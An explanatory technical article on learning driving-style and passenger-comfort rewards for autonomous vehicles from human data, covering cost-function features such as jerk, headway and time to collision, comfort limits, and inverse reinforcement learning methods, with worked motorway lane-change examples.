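# Learning driving comfort and driving style rewards for autonomous vehicles from human data

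## Driving style, comfort and rewards

Driving style is how a driver or automated driving system habitually trades off speed, smoothness and distance to others, within what is safe. Two cars that avoid collisions and obey traffic rules can still give their passengers very different rides, and people differ in which they prefer. Because of these differences, some researchers try to learn an automated car's style from human data instead of setting it by hand, as engineers have mostly done. They learn a reward, which is a numerical score for ways of driving that the car's software tries to maximize. The usual aim is comfort, which can be measured or felt. Measured comfort is based on instrument recordings of how hard the car accelerates, brakes and sways. Felt comfort is based on what riders report or show, and it may be poor even when the instruments record a smooth ride.

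A car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 75 metres behind a lorry doing 25 metres per second. The car's time headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by its own speed, is 2.5 seconds, and the gap shrinks by five metres every second. The overtaking lane is free. The car could brake very gently, at half a metre per second squared, and after ten seconds settle 50 metres behind the lorry with a headway of two seconds. It could also keep its speed and change lanes, taking either four or six seconds. The four-second change pushes the passengers sideways harder than the six-second one and produces more jerk (the rate of change of acceleration, in metres per second cubed, which people feel as a jolt). But with the six-second change, the car is 45 metres from the lorry by the time it has left the lane, a headway of 1.5 seconds, compared with 55 metres for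 the quicker change. All three responses are safe, but a passenger who is late for a train and a passenger who is reading will probably rank them differently.

### From trajectories to a cost

Each of these responses is a trajectory, meaning a vehicle's path together with its timing. The planner is the part of the car's software that searches for the best trajectory. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner at Volkswagen that samples many combinations of acceleration and wheel angle in every planning cycle. It uses these to build a large set of trajectories, including lane following, lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, and selects the one with the highest reward among those that satisfy fixed constraints. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that ran on dozens of test vehicles. It computes a trajectory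 for each lane in parallel and compares them to decide whether to change lanes.

A comparison of this kind needs numbers. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory, such as squared jerk summed over time. A weight is the number that fixes how much a feature counts. In most planners the cost of a trajectory $\tau$ is simply the sum of weight times feature,

$$C(\tau) = w_1 f_1(\tau) + w_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots + w_K f_K(\tau),$$

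and the planner picks the trajectory for which this sum is smallest. *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) lists speed, acceleration, jerk and distance to other vehicles as typical features and notes that most learning-based methods combine them linearly in this way. Reward is the same quantity with the sign reversed. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, people in motion planning and control speak of a cost and minimise it, while people in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, speak of a reward and maximise it.

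The motorway example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose three features describe each trajectory: harshness, closeness to the lorry, and time lost. The scores below are invented, but their order follows the situation above. Only the weight on closeness changes, while the other two stay at 1.

| Trajectory | Harshness | Closeness | Time lost | Cost, closeness weight 1 | Cost, closeness weight 3 | Cost, closeness weight 6 |
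|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 | **15** |
| Change lanes in 4 seconds | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | **10** | 16 |
| Change lanes in 6 seconds | 2 | 3 | 0 | **5** | 11 | 20 |

The planner chooses the slow lane change when the closeness weight is 1, the quick lane change when it is 3, and staying behind the lorry when it is 6. The road, the lorry and the three trajectories are the same in each case. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply every cost by ten and leave the choice unchanged.

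Designers usually try to keep safety out of this trade-off. In the Volkswagen planner, the constraints apply whatever the weights are, so changing the reward alters the driving style but should not make the drive unsafe. Safety and style are not always fully separated. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a cost with six adjustable weights: for keeping to the reference path, holding the desired speed, and avoiding large steering angles, hard acceleration, quick steering movements and small risks of collision. A seventh, very large weight is fixed and applies once the predicted probability of a collision passes a threshold. Below that threshold, how much risk to accept is treated as part of the driving style.

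### Why the weights are hard to set by hand

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used motorway driving to explain why a reward is hard to write by hand. A driver wants to keep a safe following distance, stay away from the kerb and further still from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed, perhaps keep to the middle lane, and not change lanes too often. A reward has to specify the exact trade-offs among these aims. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write such a reward with any confidence. They added that the goal may be easy to state in English, for instance as "personal happiness", but that this does not help a program that has to compute it from the positions and speeds of cars.

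In practice, engineers adjust the weights, watch the car, and adjust again. Knox and colleagues reviewed published rewards for reinforcement learning in driving and wrote to the researchers behind them. All eight teams that described how they arrived at their reward had started with a linear one, then changed weights or features by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

The number of weights is one obstacle. *PlannerForge* (2026), a system for testing planners, works with one planner that has thirteen named weights and another that has seven channels of a different kind, so an engineer who finds a good "Comfort" setting for the first cannot copy its numbers into the second. The weights also interact. In the table, an engineer who raises the weight on closeness from 1 to 3 to make the car calmer gets a brisker lane change instead, and must raise it to 6 before the car settles behind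 the lorry. Features overlap too, since trajectories with high acceleration tend to have high jerk, and Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that this overlap can make a tuned planner unstable. Their reward for Baidu's cars used 21 raw features. They report that judging one set of parameters takes thousands of driving scenarios or more, and that a set that works in simple scenarios often needs more tuning in harder ones.

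The features also have different units, and physics does not determine how many seconds of delay one unit of squared jerk is worth. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and find no intuitive guidelines for balancing the four. They also find no comfort standard that would suit a reward, since the existing industry standard concerns vibrations that reach a passenger's spine. Several of the rewards they reviewed had no comfort term. Where designers do include comfort, the weights tend to be round numbers. The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds 2 times a score for time to collision and 1.5 times a score for headway, and subtracts squared jerk. This formula is easy to read, but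 the weight of 1.5 does not correspond to anything a passenger could report.

Hand-set rewards can also get basic preferences wrong. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine published rewards for which they could work out both scores, seven gave the crash a higher score. These were research rewards, and one came from a racing game, so the result does not describe cars on public roads, but it shows that experts can publish weights without noticing that they contradict a preference nearly everyone shares. Preferences about comfort vary much more from person to person, so it is harder to check weights against them.

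Even a well-tuned set of weights yields a single driving style. As Martinez-Baselga and colleagues point out, engineers typically tune the weights before the car goes into use and then leave them fixed, but passengers' wishes vary with urgency, physical condition and traffic. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls the use of fixed weights the "one-size-fits-all" approach and says it misses, for example, differences in tolerance for risk in lane changes. Few passengers could translate a complaint such as "I am feeling dizzy" into values for six weights.

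### What can be learned from people

People who cannot state their trade-offs still act on them, and reward learning uses those acts as evidence. The literature draws on four main kinds of data:

- A demonstration is a recording of a person driving manually. It is rich, since every second of it contains choices about speed, distance and steering.
- A comparison is the answer to a preference query, a question that asks a person which of two or more trajectories they prefer. Each answer carries little information, but the person does not have to drive.
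- An intervention is a driver's voluntary correction of an active driving function, by pedal, steering wheel or set speed. It arises in ordinary use and concerns the automated ride itself.
- A reaction is something a rider shows or reports during the ride without steering it, such as an expression of unease or a rating.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works mainly from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) poses the opposite problem of extracting a reward from observed behaviour, assuming that behaviour is optimal. Suppose a driver in the motorway example makes the four-second lane change, and her weights on harshness and time lost are both 1. Her weight on closeness must then lie between 2 and 5, because below 2 she would have chosen the slower lane change,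 and above 5 she would have stayed behind the lorry. Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption of optimality, so their driver tries to maximise a reward but need not succeed.

Preference-based reward learning infers the same weights from answers to queries. Basu's dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, describes the basic procedure, which is to show a person several pairs of trajectories in turn and ask which of each pair they prefer. If someone sees only the two lane changes and picks the quicker one, their weight on closeness is above 2, but the answer sets no upper limit. Further pairs narrow the range. The method relies on the fact that, as Knox and colleagues observe, people can sometimes easily judge which of two drives is better even if they could not score either one consistently.

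People are less consistent than this arithmetic assumes, so most methods treat a choice as probabilistic evidence of the reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a general model in which the probability that a person chooses an option grows exponentially with its reward. A demonstration is then a choice among all the trajectories the driver could have driven, a comparison is a choice between the two on offer, and a correction is a choice among possible adjustments. Maximum entropy IRL, a widely used method for learning from demonstrations, uses the same exponential rule. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this model to all three kinds of feedback and to switching a machine off. Because every kind of data gives evidence about the same reward, researchers can in principle combine them.

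More data does not always single out one set of weights because, as Rosbach and colleagues note, many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learned driving will score nearly as well as the expert's on the expert's own reward, but their algorithm may not recover that reward. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests artificial passengers whose emotional signals the researchers constructed. One passenger, "Alice", responded only to speed, and the method gave speed between 0.865 and 0.983 of the total weight. For "Bob", the learned weights could not serve as estimates of the numbers used to construct his signal, because acceleration also affected his later motion sickness, and different divisions of the weight between acceleration and motion sickness explained similar preferences. This may not matter for a car that only has to drive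 in a way that suits Bob, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to read the weights as a description of what he cares about.

### Three targets

"What the person wants" can mean at least three things. A person's own style is how they drive, their preferred style is how they want to be driven, and their felt comfort is how comfortable they feel during a particular ride. Questionnaires often capture a fourth, perceived style, which is how people think they drive. A method can capture one of these without capturing the others.

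IRL from demonstrations tries to learn a person's own driving style, which is useful for finding their preferred style only if the two match. Whether they do is disputed. Basu reports that people in a driving simulator wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did, while *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites studies on both sides. Comparisons measure the preferred style more directly, but people who judge two animations on a screen don't feel the motion and may choose differently in a moving seat.

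Interventions come from people using the system, which brings them closer to the preferred style, but they are imperfect examples of it. Schwager and colleagues explain that drivers tend to react late and then overcorrect, so a system that replayed their pedal movements exactly would copy the delay and the overcorrection along with the driver's preference.

A passenger's comfort can depend on more than how smooth the trajectory is. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than the passenger would like. The driver has seen the obstacle and the stop is safe, but the passenger is briefly afraid because they cannot tell whether the driver has noticed it. A reward based only on acceleration and jerk does not account for this fear. Passengers' reactions do reflect it, but a frightened face alone does not show whether the cause was the late braking, the speed or the lorry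 in the next lane.

The choice of target also determines what counts as success. According to Schwager and colleagues, earlier work on personalised driving functions mostly measured how accurately a model reproduced a driver's manual driving. This measure tests how well the model matches the driver's own style. These studies generally did not let drivers use the personalised function and ask whether they were more satisfied with it.

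## Turning comfort into measurable features

A learning method can only find weights for features that its designers chose to compute. If none of the features changes when a car gets closer to the lorry ahead, human data cannot teach the car to keep its distance. Each of the usual features corresponds only roughly to something a rider can feel.

### Acceleration and jerk

Longitudinal acceleration is the rate at which the car's speed changes. Riders feel it as a push into the backrest or, when the car brakes, as a pull towards the seat belt. Lateral acceleration is the speed multiplied by the rate at which the car turns, $a_{\text{lat}} = v\,\omega$, and riders feel it as a sideways force against which the seat gives less support. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, average the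 squares of both accelerations and of longitudinal jerk over the $N$ time steps of a trajectory, each $\Delta t$ long:

$$f_{\text{lon}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{\text{lon},i}^2, \qquad f_{\text{lat}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{\text{lat},i}^2, \qquad f_{\text{jerk}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{a_{\text{lon},i}-a_{\text{lon},i-1}}{\Delta t}\right)^2$$

Squaring acceleration makes braking count as much as speeding up at the same rate, and doubling an acceleration quadruples its penalty. Such sums suit a planner, which can add the terms one by one as it extends a trajectory. But the total does not depend on when each acceleration occurs or whether the rider expected it. For example, a lane change that starts briskly and ends gently has the same total squared acceleration and jerk as the same maneuver reversed in time.

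Another problem with jerk is that its value depends on how researchers process the recording. Differentiating an acceleration signal magnifies its noise, so they smooth the signal first, but smoothing can remove the jolts they are looking for. Proposed limits also vary widely. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) cite a survey of public transport studies in which jerk above 2.94 m/s³ was considered unlikely to be acceptable, and a study of Swedish trains in which the 50% comfort threshold for sideways jerk was 0.6 m/s³.

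### The lane change in numbers

For the car behind the lorry, the features follow from the shape of the lane change. A common choice is a quintic, a fifth-order polynomial that starts and ends with no sideways speed and no sideways acceleration. With lane width $D$ and duration $T$, the sideways position at time $t$ is

$$y(t) = D\,(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5), \qquad s = t/T.$$

Differentiating twice gives the lateral acceleration, which peaks at $5.77\,D/T^2$ about a fifth of the way through and again, in the opposite direction, about a fifth from the end. Differentiating once more gives the jerk, which is largest at the start and end, at $60\,D/T^3$. The integral of squared jerk over the manoeuvre is $720\,D^2/T^5$. For a lane 3.5 metres wide, the two lane changes compare as follows.

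| Feature | 4 seconds | 6 seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 1.26 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Peak jerk (m/s³) | 3.28 | 0.97 | 3.4 |
| Integrated squared jerk (m²/s⁵) | 8.61 | 1.13 | 7.6 |
| Gap to the lorry on leaving the lane (m) | 55 | 45 | 1.2 |
| Time headway at that moment (s) | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.2 |
| Time to collision at that moment (s) | 11 | 9 | 1.2 |

The slower change is smoother on all three motion features, but the size of the difference depends on the feature. The quick change is a little over twice as harsh when measured by peak acceleration and more than seven times as harsh when measured by integrated squared jerk. Averaging the squared jerk over the manoeuvre, as Wu and colleagues do, raises the ratio to 11.4, because the slower change's total is divided by a longer duration.

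The duration of a manoeuvre can also be a feature. A rider may experience a long lane change as drifting, or dislike the time spent straddling two lanes, and neither complaint is about acceleration. However, duration alone does not describe how the movement is spread over that time, and some planners fix the duration in advance. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) generate between 10 and 30 candidate trajectories with quintic sideways motion and assume that every manoeuvre ends at the five-second planning horizon. Because all the candidate lane changes last five seconds, a passenger's preference for four seconds over six cannot affect the choice.

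### What riders' ratings show

De Winkel and colleagues tested how acceleration and jerk relate to comfort. Their 23 participants sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform, and felt 136 short pulses of acceleration forwards, backwards and to either side. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³. The participants scored each pulse against a reference pulse with a set score of 100. Afterwards they said which scores they would call "excellent", "good", "terrible" and so on, which let the researchers convert everyone's scores to one seven-point scale. The table gives the highest peak acceleration for each rating, based on smooth pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

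| Verdict | Forwards (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 1.87 |

By these thresholds the six-second lane change is good and the four-second one is bad, but this extrapolates from the data. The platform could move only about half a metre either way, so the longest pulses lasted about two and a half seconds, and the slowest pulses received the worst ratings for their size. Real lane changes, which are slower still, might therefore feel worse than the table suggests. They might also feel better, because passengers can usually see them coming, and participants said that being unable to predict the pulses was itself uncomfortable.

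De Winkel and colleagues had predicted that discomfort would rise with jerk, but higher jerk made a pulse slightly more comfortable for 12 of the 23 participants and less comfortable for only six. This is probably because a pulse with more jerk ends sooner for a given peak acceleration. Some participants said that the shortest pulses hardly bothered them, while others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment cannot separate the effects of jerk and duration, and the researchers do not rule out that more jerk adds discomfort, especially in abrupt braking, which they did not test.

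In their model of all participants together, one extra m/s² of sideways acceleration worsens the rating by about 3 points out of seven, while one extra m/s³ of jerk improves it by 0.05. The model makes the quicker of the two lane changes about 2.1 points worse because of its acceleration and 0.1 points better because of its jerk. A reward that penalised only jerk would still score the slower change higher, since acceleration and jerk rise together when a car covers the same 3.5 metres in less time. It would be less reliable for comparing a short dab on the brakes with a long, firm stop, because one can have more jerk while the other has more deceleration.

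Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, cite the experiment as showing that designers should reduce jerk. Their reward gives jerk a weight of 2 and acceleration a weight of 0.3, although the average effect in the experiment was in the opposite direction.

Peak acceleration also predicted the ratings better than averaged acceleration did. Models based on peak acceleration accounted for 75% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, compared with 57% for models based on root mean square acceleration (the square root of the average squared acceleration). The standard vibration formula in ISO 2631, which also averages, accounted for 24%. The participants were a small group of university staff and students with an average age of 29, but the results are a reason to doubt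 that averaged squares are enough on their own. A planner can include a peak as a feature if it tracks the highest value so far.

Comfort depends on how acceleration and jerk develop during a manoeuvre, as well as on how large they are. In *Comfort in automated driving* (Bellem, Thiel and colleagues, 2018), 72 people in a simulator rated three versions each of a lane change, an acceleration and a deceleration. The versions differed in how acceleration and jerk developed. For speeding up, the results favoured keeping both as small as possible. For lane changes, they favoured small accelerations and an early sign that the car had begun to move. The thesis *Comfort in Automated Driving*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that participants preferred lane changes that were symmetrical and started early. Total squared jerk cannot reward an early start, because a late start with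 the mirror-image shape has the same total.

Participants preferred two artificial profiles for slowing down, and the profile that imitated a human driver was their least favorite. This complicates learning from demonstrations, because a car that copied human braking perfectly would have braked in the way participants liked least.

Bellem and colleagues found that personality had no effect on which version of a manoeuvre people preferred, and that how participants described their own driving had only a marginal effect. *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* reports more discomfort among young women with a defensive driving style, little affinity for technology and low initial trust in automation, with trust mattering most. These findings can both be right, because the first concerns which manoeuvre people prefer and the second concerns how much discomfort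 they report over a whole drive. An anxious rider and a relaxed one may rank three lane changes in the same order but differ in how uncomfortable they find all of them.

### Distance, time to collision and speed

A smooth car can still make its passengers nervous by driving too close, so *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025) studies "proxemic" (distance-related) factors as well as the car's motion.

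Time headway, $h = d/v$ for a gap $d$ and a speed $v$, is in effect the time the car has to react. It is a natural measure on a motorway but not in slow traffic, because it grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. Kumar and colleagues, whose car has to stop at traffic lights, instead use a desired gap in metres, $d^* = 2 + 1.5\,v$, which is still two metres when the car is stationary. Their reward is 1 at the desired gap and falls to 0.79 at half or double that distance. At 30 m/s the desired gap would be 47 metres, so gaps of 55 and 45 metres would score 0.99 and 1.00. Kumar and colleagues want cars to use road space efficiently, and their formula does not treat closeness as a discomfort until the gap is well below the target. A nervous passenger might prefer the lane change with the 55-metre gap.

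Headway also leaves out the speed of the vehicle ahead. Time to collision includes it: it is the gap divided by the closing speed, $\text{TTC} = d/(v - v_{\text{ahead}})$. Kumar and colleagues apply a penalty only below four seconds,

$$f_{\text{TTC}} = \left(\frac{\text{TTC}}{4}\right)^2 - 1 \quad \text{if } 0 \le \text{TTC} < 4,$$

and zero otherwise. The car in the example starts 15 seconds from a collision and leaves the lane at 11 or 9 seconds, so neither lane change costs anything. Time to collision has its own blind spot, since a car that follows five metres behind a lorry at exactly the lorry's speed is never going to hit it, and the penalty is zero. At 25 m/s its headway is 0.2 seconds, which most passengers would find alarming. A reward that is meant to cover both situations needs both features.

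Wu and colleagues use a different distance feature for merging at roundabouts. They predict the smallest distance $d$ between two cars over the next second and compute $e^{-d}$, which is 1 at contact and below 0.01 at five metres. This suits cars that pass close together, but at motorway distances the feature is practically zero, so no weight could make the difference between 45 and 55 metres matter.

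Speed deviation measures how far the car is from its desired speed, usually as the average of $(v - v_{\text{desired}})^2$. Riders feel impatient when the car is too slow, and perhaps uneasy when it is too fast. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, staying behind the lorry gives a value of 25 m²/s² once the car has settled, and changing lanes gives zero. Wu and colleagues use the speed limit as the desired speed, so a driver who likes to travel 10 km/h below the limit registers a constant deviation even when driving at the speed they want. Kumar and colleagues penalise only speeds above the limit, which removes that problem but means the term no longer penalises driving too slowly.

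### What normalisation does to a weight

Because the features differ in unit and size, designers usually rescale them before combining them. Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the data set, which puts all of them between 0 and 1. Each weight then gives the penalty for going from zero to the largest value in that data set, rather than for a fixed amount of jerk or acceleration. In one of their roundabouts, the learned weight was 1 for longitudinal acceleration and 0.363 for jerk. Because these weights apply to the rescaled features, they don't show that drivers minded 1 m/s³ of jerk about a third as much as 1 m/s² of acceleration.

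A single recording can greatly change the normalised values, as the two lane changes show. If the four-second change is the harshest in the data, the two have normalised squared jerk of 1 and 0.13, a difference of 0.87. If someone then adds an emergency swerve that covers the same 3.5 metres in two and a half seconds, its integrated squared jerk is about 90. The values for the two ordinary lane changes fall to 0.095 and 0.013, and the difference between them to 0.08. With the same weight, comfort now counts for about a tenth of what it did, and the planner may switch to the quicker change although nobody's preferences have changed. Learning the weight again would correct for this, but the new weight would be about ten times larger.

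Dividing by a fixed constant avoids this dependence on the data, though the constant is still a choice. Kumar and colleagues divide jerk by 150 m/s³, the jerk produced by going from the car's hardest braking to its hardest acceleration within one time step of 0.04 seconds. They then take the fourth root, so a jerk of 15 m/s³ is penalized only twice as much as a jerk of 1 m/s³. With squaring, the penalty would be 225 times as large. They also divide braking by 4 m/s² and speeding up by 2 m/s² before taking a square root, so 1 m/s² gives a penalty of 0.5 for braking and 0.71 for speeding up. De Winkel's participants, if anything, were slightly less tolerant of backward pulses than of forward ones. A term's weight is hard to interpret without its scaling and exponent.

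### Discomfort that builds up

Motion sickness is different from the momentary discomfort of a jolt. De Winkel and colleagues explain that it comes from prolonged slow movements and causes fatigue and poorer mental performance as well as nausea. A car in stop-and-go traffic might accelerate or brake at 0.5 m/s² every few seconds for half an hour. Each of those pulses would rate as "very good" in the table above, but a susceptible passenger could still feel ill by the end of the trip.

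Adding up squared accelerations does not solve this, even though the total grows with time. The sum is the same whether the car sways slowly or quickly, while sickness depends heavily on the rhythm. It also charges the same price for a brake application in the first minute and in the thirtieth, when the passenger may be close to vomiting. A measure of sickness needs a memory. In its simplest form it could be a level that rises with each slow movement and drains away gradually,

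$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,M_t + g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the current motion, weighted towards slow rhythms, and $\lambda$ is the rate of recovery. The cost would then have to climb steeply as $M$ approaches the level at which the passenger feels sick. If the cost were simply proportional to $M$, it would reduce to another weighted sum of separate moments. Even a good measure is difficult for a planner to use when it looks five seconds ahead and the consequences arrive twenty minutes later.

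A master's thesis by van der Slot uses separate filters for motion sickness and general discomfort, which weight motion by its frequency. A controller with the motion sickness filter reduced sickness by up to 30.7% compared with a basic controller. One with the general discomfort filter brought improvements of up to 10.7% in a double lane change.

### Limits instead of costs

Engineers can also leave comfort out of the reward and forbid uncomfortable movements. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) does this for driving policies that learn by trial and error in a simulator. Every tenth of a second, such a policy picks one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. Without limits, it can go from full braking to full throttle in a single step, and the researchers found that policies learned to avoid collisions by making violent last-moment manoeuvres.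 More than a quarter of their steps were outside the range of even aggressive human driving.

The limits cover longitudinal and lateral acceleration and jerk. They are hard to enforce because lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, so at twice the speed the car may use only about a quarter of the steering angle. If the simulator cuts off every command at the limit, many of the 91 actions become identical at high speed and the car loses fine control. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead calculate at every step which combinations of acceleration and steering rate stay within the limits, choose a rectangle of these combinations, and spread the 91 actions across it. Where possible, the middle action repeats what the car just did.

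Their policies trained on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and drove in 10,000 others. Without comfort limits, 98.74% of the simulated cars reached their goal and 0.48% collided. With limits set at the extremes of human driving, 96.89% reached the goal and 1.65% collided. With tighter limits, based on what seated passengers tolerate, 92.73% reached the goal and 2.27% collided. The researchers think the collision rate without limits is low partly because the cars could swerve in ways no occupant would accept. They acknowledge that tighter limits leave the car less able to react defensively. No one rode in these cars, so the results show compliance with the limits, not how comfortable the ride felt.

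Under the looser limits, the cars spent about 74% of their driving time in the range of longitudinal acceleration that the researchers classify as aggressive. The limits did not discourage this, because a limit makes everything below it equally acceptable. If an engineer capped sideways acceleration at 0.98 m/s², the "so-so" threshold from de Winkel's experiment, a quintic lane change would take at least about 4.5 seconds. The cap would not help the car choose between a five-second change and a six-second one, and it could not represent one passenger's willingness to accept a firmer movement to stay further from the lorry. Limits on acceleration and jerk also do not account for headway, or for sickness that accumulates from movements well within those limits.

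A penalty in the reward has the opposite weakness, because the car will still make a violent manoeuvre whenever the gain elsewhere in the reward is large enough. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore see limits and rewards as complementary, with limits to exclude trajectories no passenger would accept and a reward to choose among the rest.

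## Inferring a reward from a person's own driving

A driver who overtakes the same lorry twice may change lanes in four seconds the first time and six the second, whereas a planner with fixed weights would do the same thing both times. Methods that learn from demonstrations therefore usually compare averages over many trajectories.

### Matching the driver's averages

If a reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward that a way of driving earns depends only on the average value of each feature. Abbeel and Ng can therefore guarantee a reward close to the driver's by matching the driver's feature averages, without knowing the driver's weights, as long as those weights are bounded. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the driver beats every policy computed so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and repeats until the margin is negligible.

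They tested this on a simulated motorway, with a car that travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other traffic. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, ranging from careful driving that avoided collisions and kept to the right to hitting as many cars as possible. The careful demonstration spent 60% of its time in the right-hand lane, and so did the learned policy. The match was looser for the collision-seeking style, where the demonstration spent 47% of its time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent only 32%.

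Drivers with the same averages can drive differently. For example, someone who always takes five seconds to change lanes has the same average duration as someone who alternates between four and six. A method that works with averages therefore needs a rule for choosing among all the driving patterns that fit them.

### From averages to probabilities

The rule that gives maximum entropy IRL its name comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the driver's averages, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. It adds no preference beyond those needed for the match. If $\tilde f_k$ is the driver's average for feature $k$, the problem is to

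$$\text{maximise } -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) f_k(\tau) = \tilde f_k, \quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1.$$

To solve it, one attaches a multiplier $w_k$ to each feature constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero. The result is that $\log p(\tau)$ equals a constant minus $\sum_k w_k f_k(\tau)$, or

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad C(\tau) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\tau), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-C(\tau')}.$$

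The multipliers are the weights in a cost function. Trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra point of cost makes a trajectory 2.7 times less likely. With all three weights at 1, staying behind the lorry has a cost of 10 and a probability of 0.5%, the four-second lane change has a cost of 6 and a probability of 27%, and the six-second lane change has a cost of 5 and a probability of 73%.

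The weights that satisfy the constraints are also the ones that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The slope of the log probability with respect to a weight is the feature's expected value under the model minus its observed value, so the learner repeats the update

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[f_k] - \tilde f_k\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the model produces more jerk than the person does, jerk becomes more expensive. Suppose a driver meets the lorry ten times, makes the quick change seven times and the slow one twice, and stays behind once.

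| Feature | Expected, all weights 1 | Observed | Expected minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harshness | 2.53 | 3.30 | −0.77 |
| Closeness | 2.72 | 2.10 | +0.62 |
| Time lost | 0.04 | 0.80 | −0.76 |

The first update lowers the weights on harshness and lost time, and raises the weight on closeness. Further updates move the model's probabilities towards 70%, 20% and 10%.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to route choice rather than manoeuvres. They had more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. On trips kept out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

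### Kuderer's shortcut

Ziebart and colleagues could compute expected features step by step because a road map has a finite number of segments. Expected features are much harder to compute for a manoeuvre such as a lane change, which a car can make in infinitely many ways. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate the distribution by a bell curve around each demonstration, so a demonstration only has to be better than nearby trajectories. Their example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows an unnecessarily long route. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) instead draws random trajectories from the model, and also tests an optimisation-based substitute that takes less computation. Other researchers score a limited set of sampled candidate trajectories.

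Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration*, used a simpler approach in what became the founding study on individual driving styles. Researchers had learned styles from demonstrations before. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, for example, used demonstrations to replace an expert's hand tuning, and reported better driving for less of the expert's time. Kuderer and colleagues instead wanted ordinary users to be able to show a car their own style by driving it. Their method grew out of work on robots that move among pedestrians. Kuderer (2015), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation*, describes that work and the method's transfer to motorway driving during a stay at Bosch in Palo Alto.

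They represent a trajectory as a quintic spline, a chain of curves like the one in the lane-change example, joined smoothly end to end. Nine features describe each trajectory, covering acceleration, jerk, speed, position on the road and distance to other vehicles. Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. Start from a recorded situation and find the trajectory with the lowest cost under the current weights.
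2. Compute the nine features of that trajectory and subtract the driver's values.
3. Change each weight by a small multiple of the difference, and return to the first step.

This is the maximum entropy update, except that it uses the features of the single most likely trajectory instead of the average features over all trajectories. Learning therefore requires only the kind of optimiser the car already uses for planning. The approximation is reasonable if the driver is close to optimal, because nearly all the probability then lies near the best trajectory.

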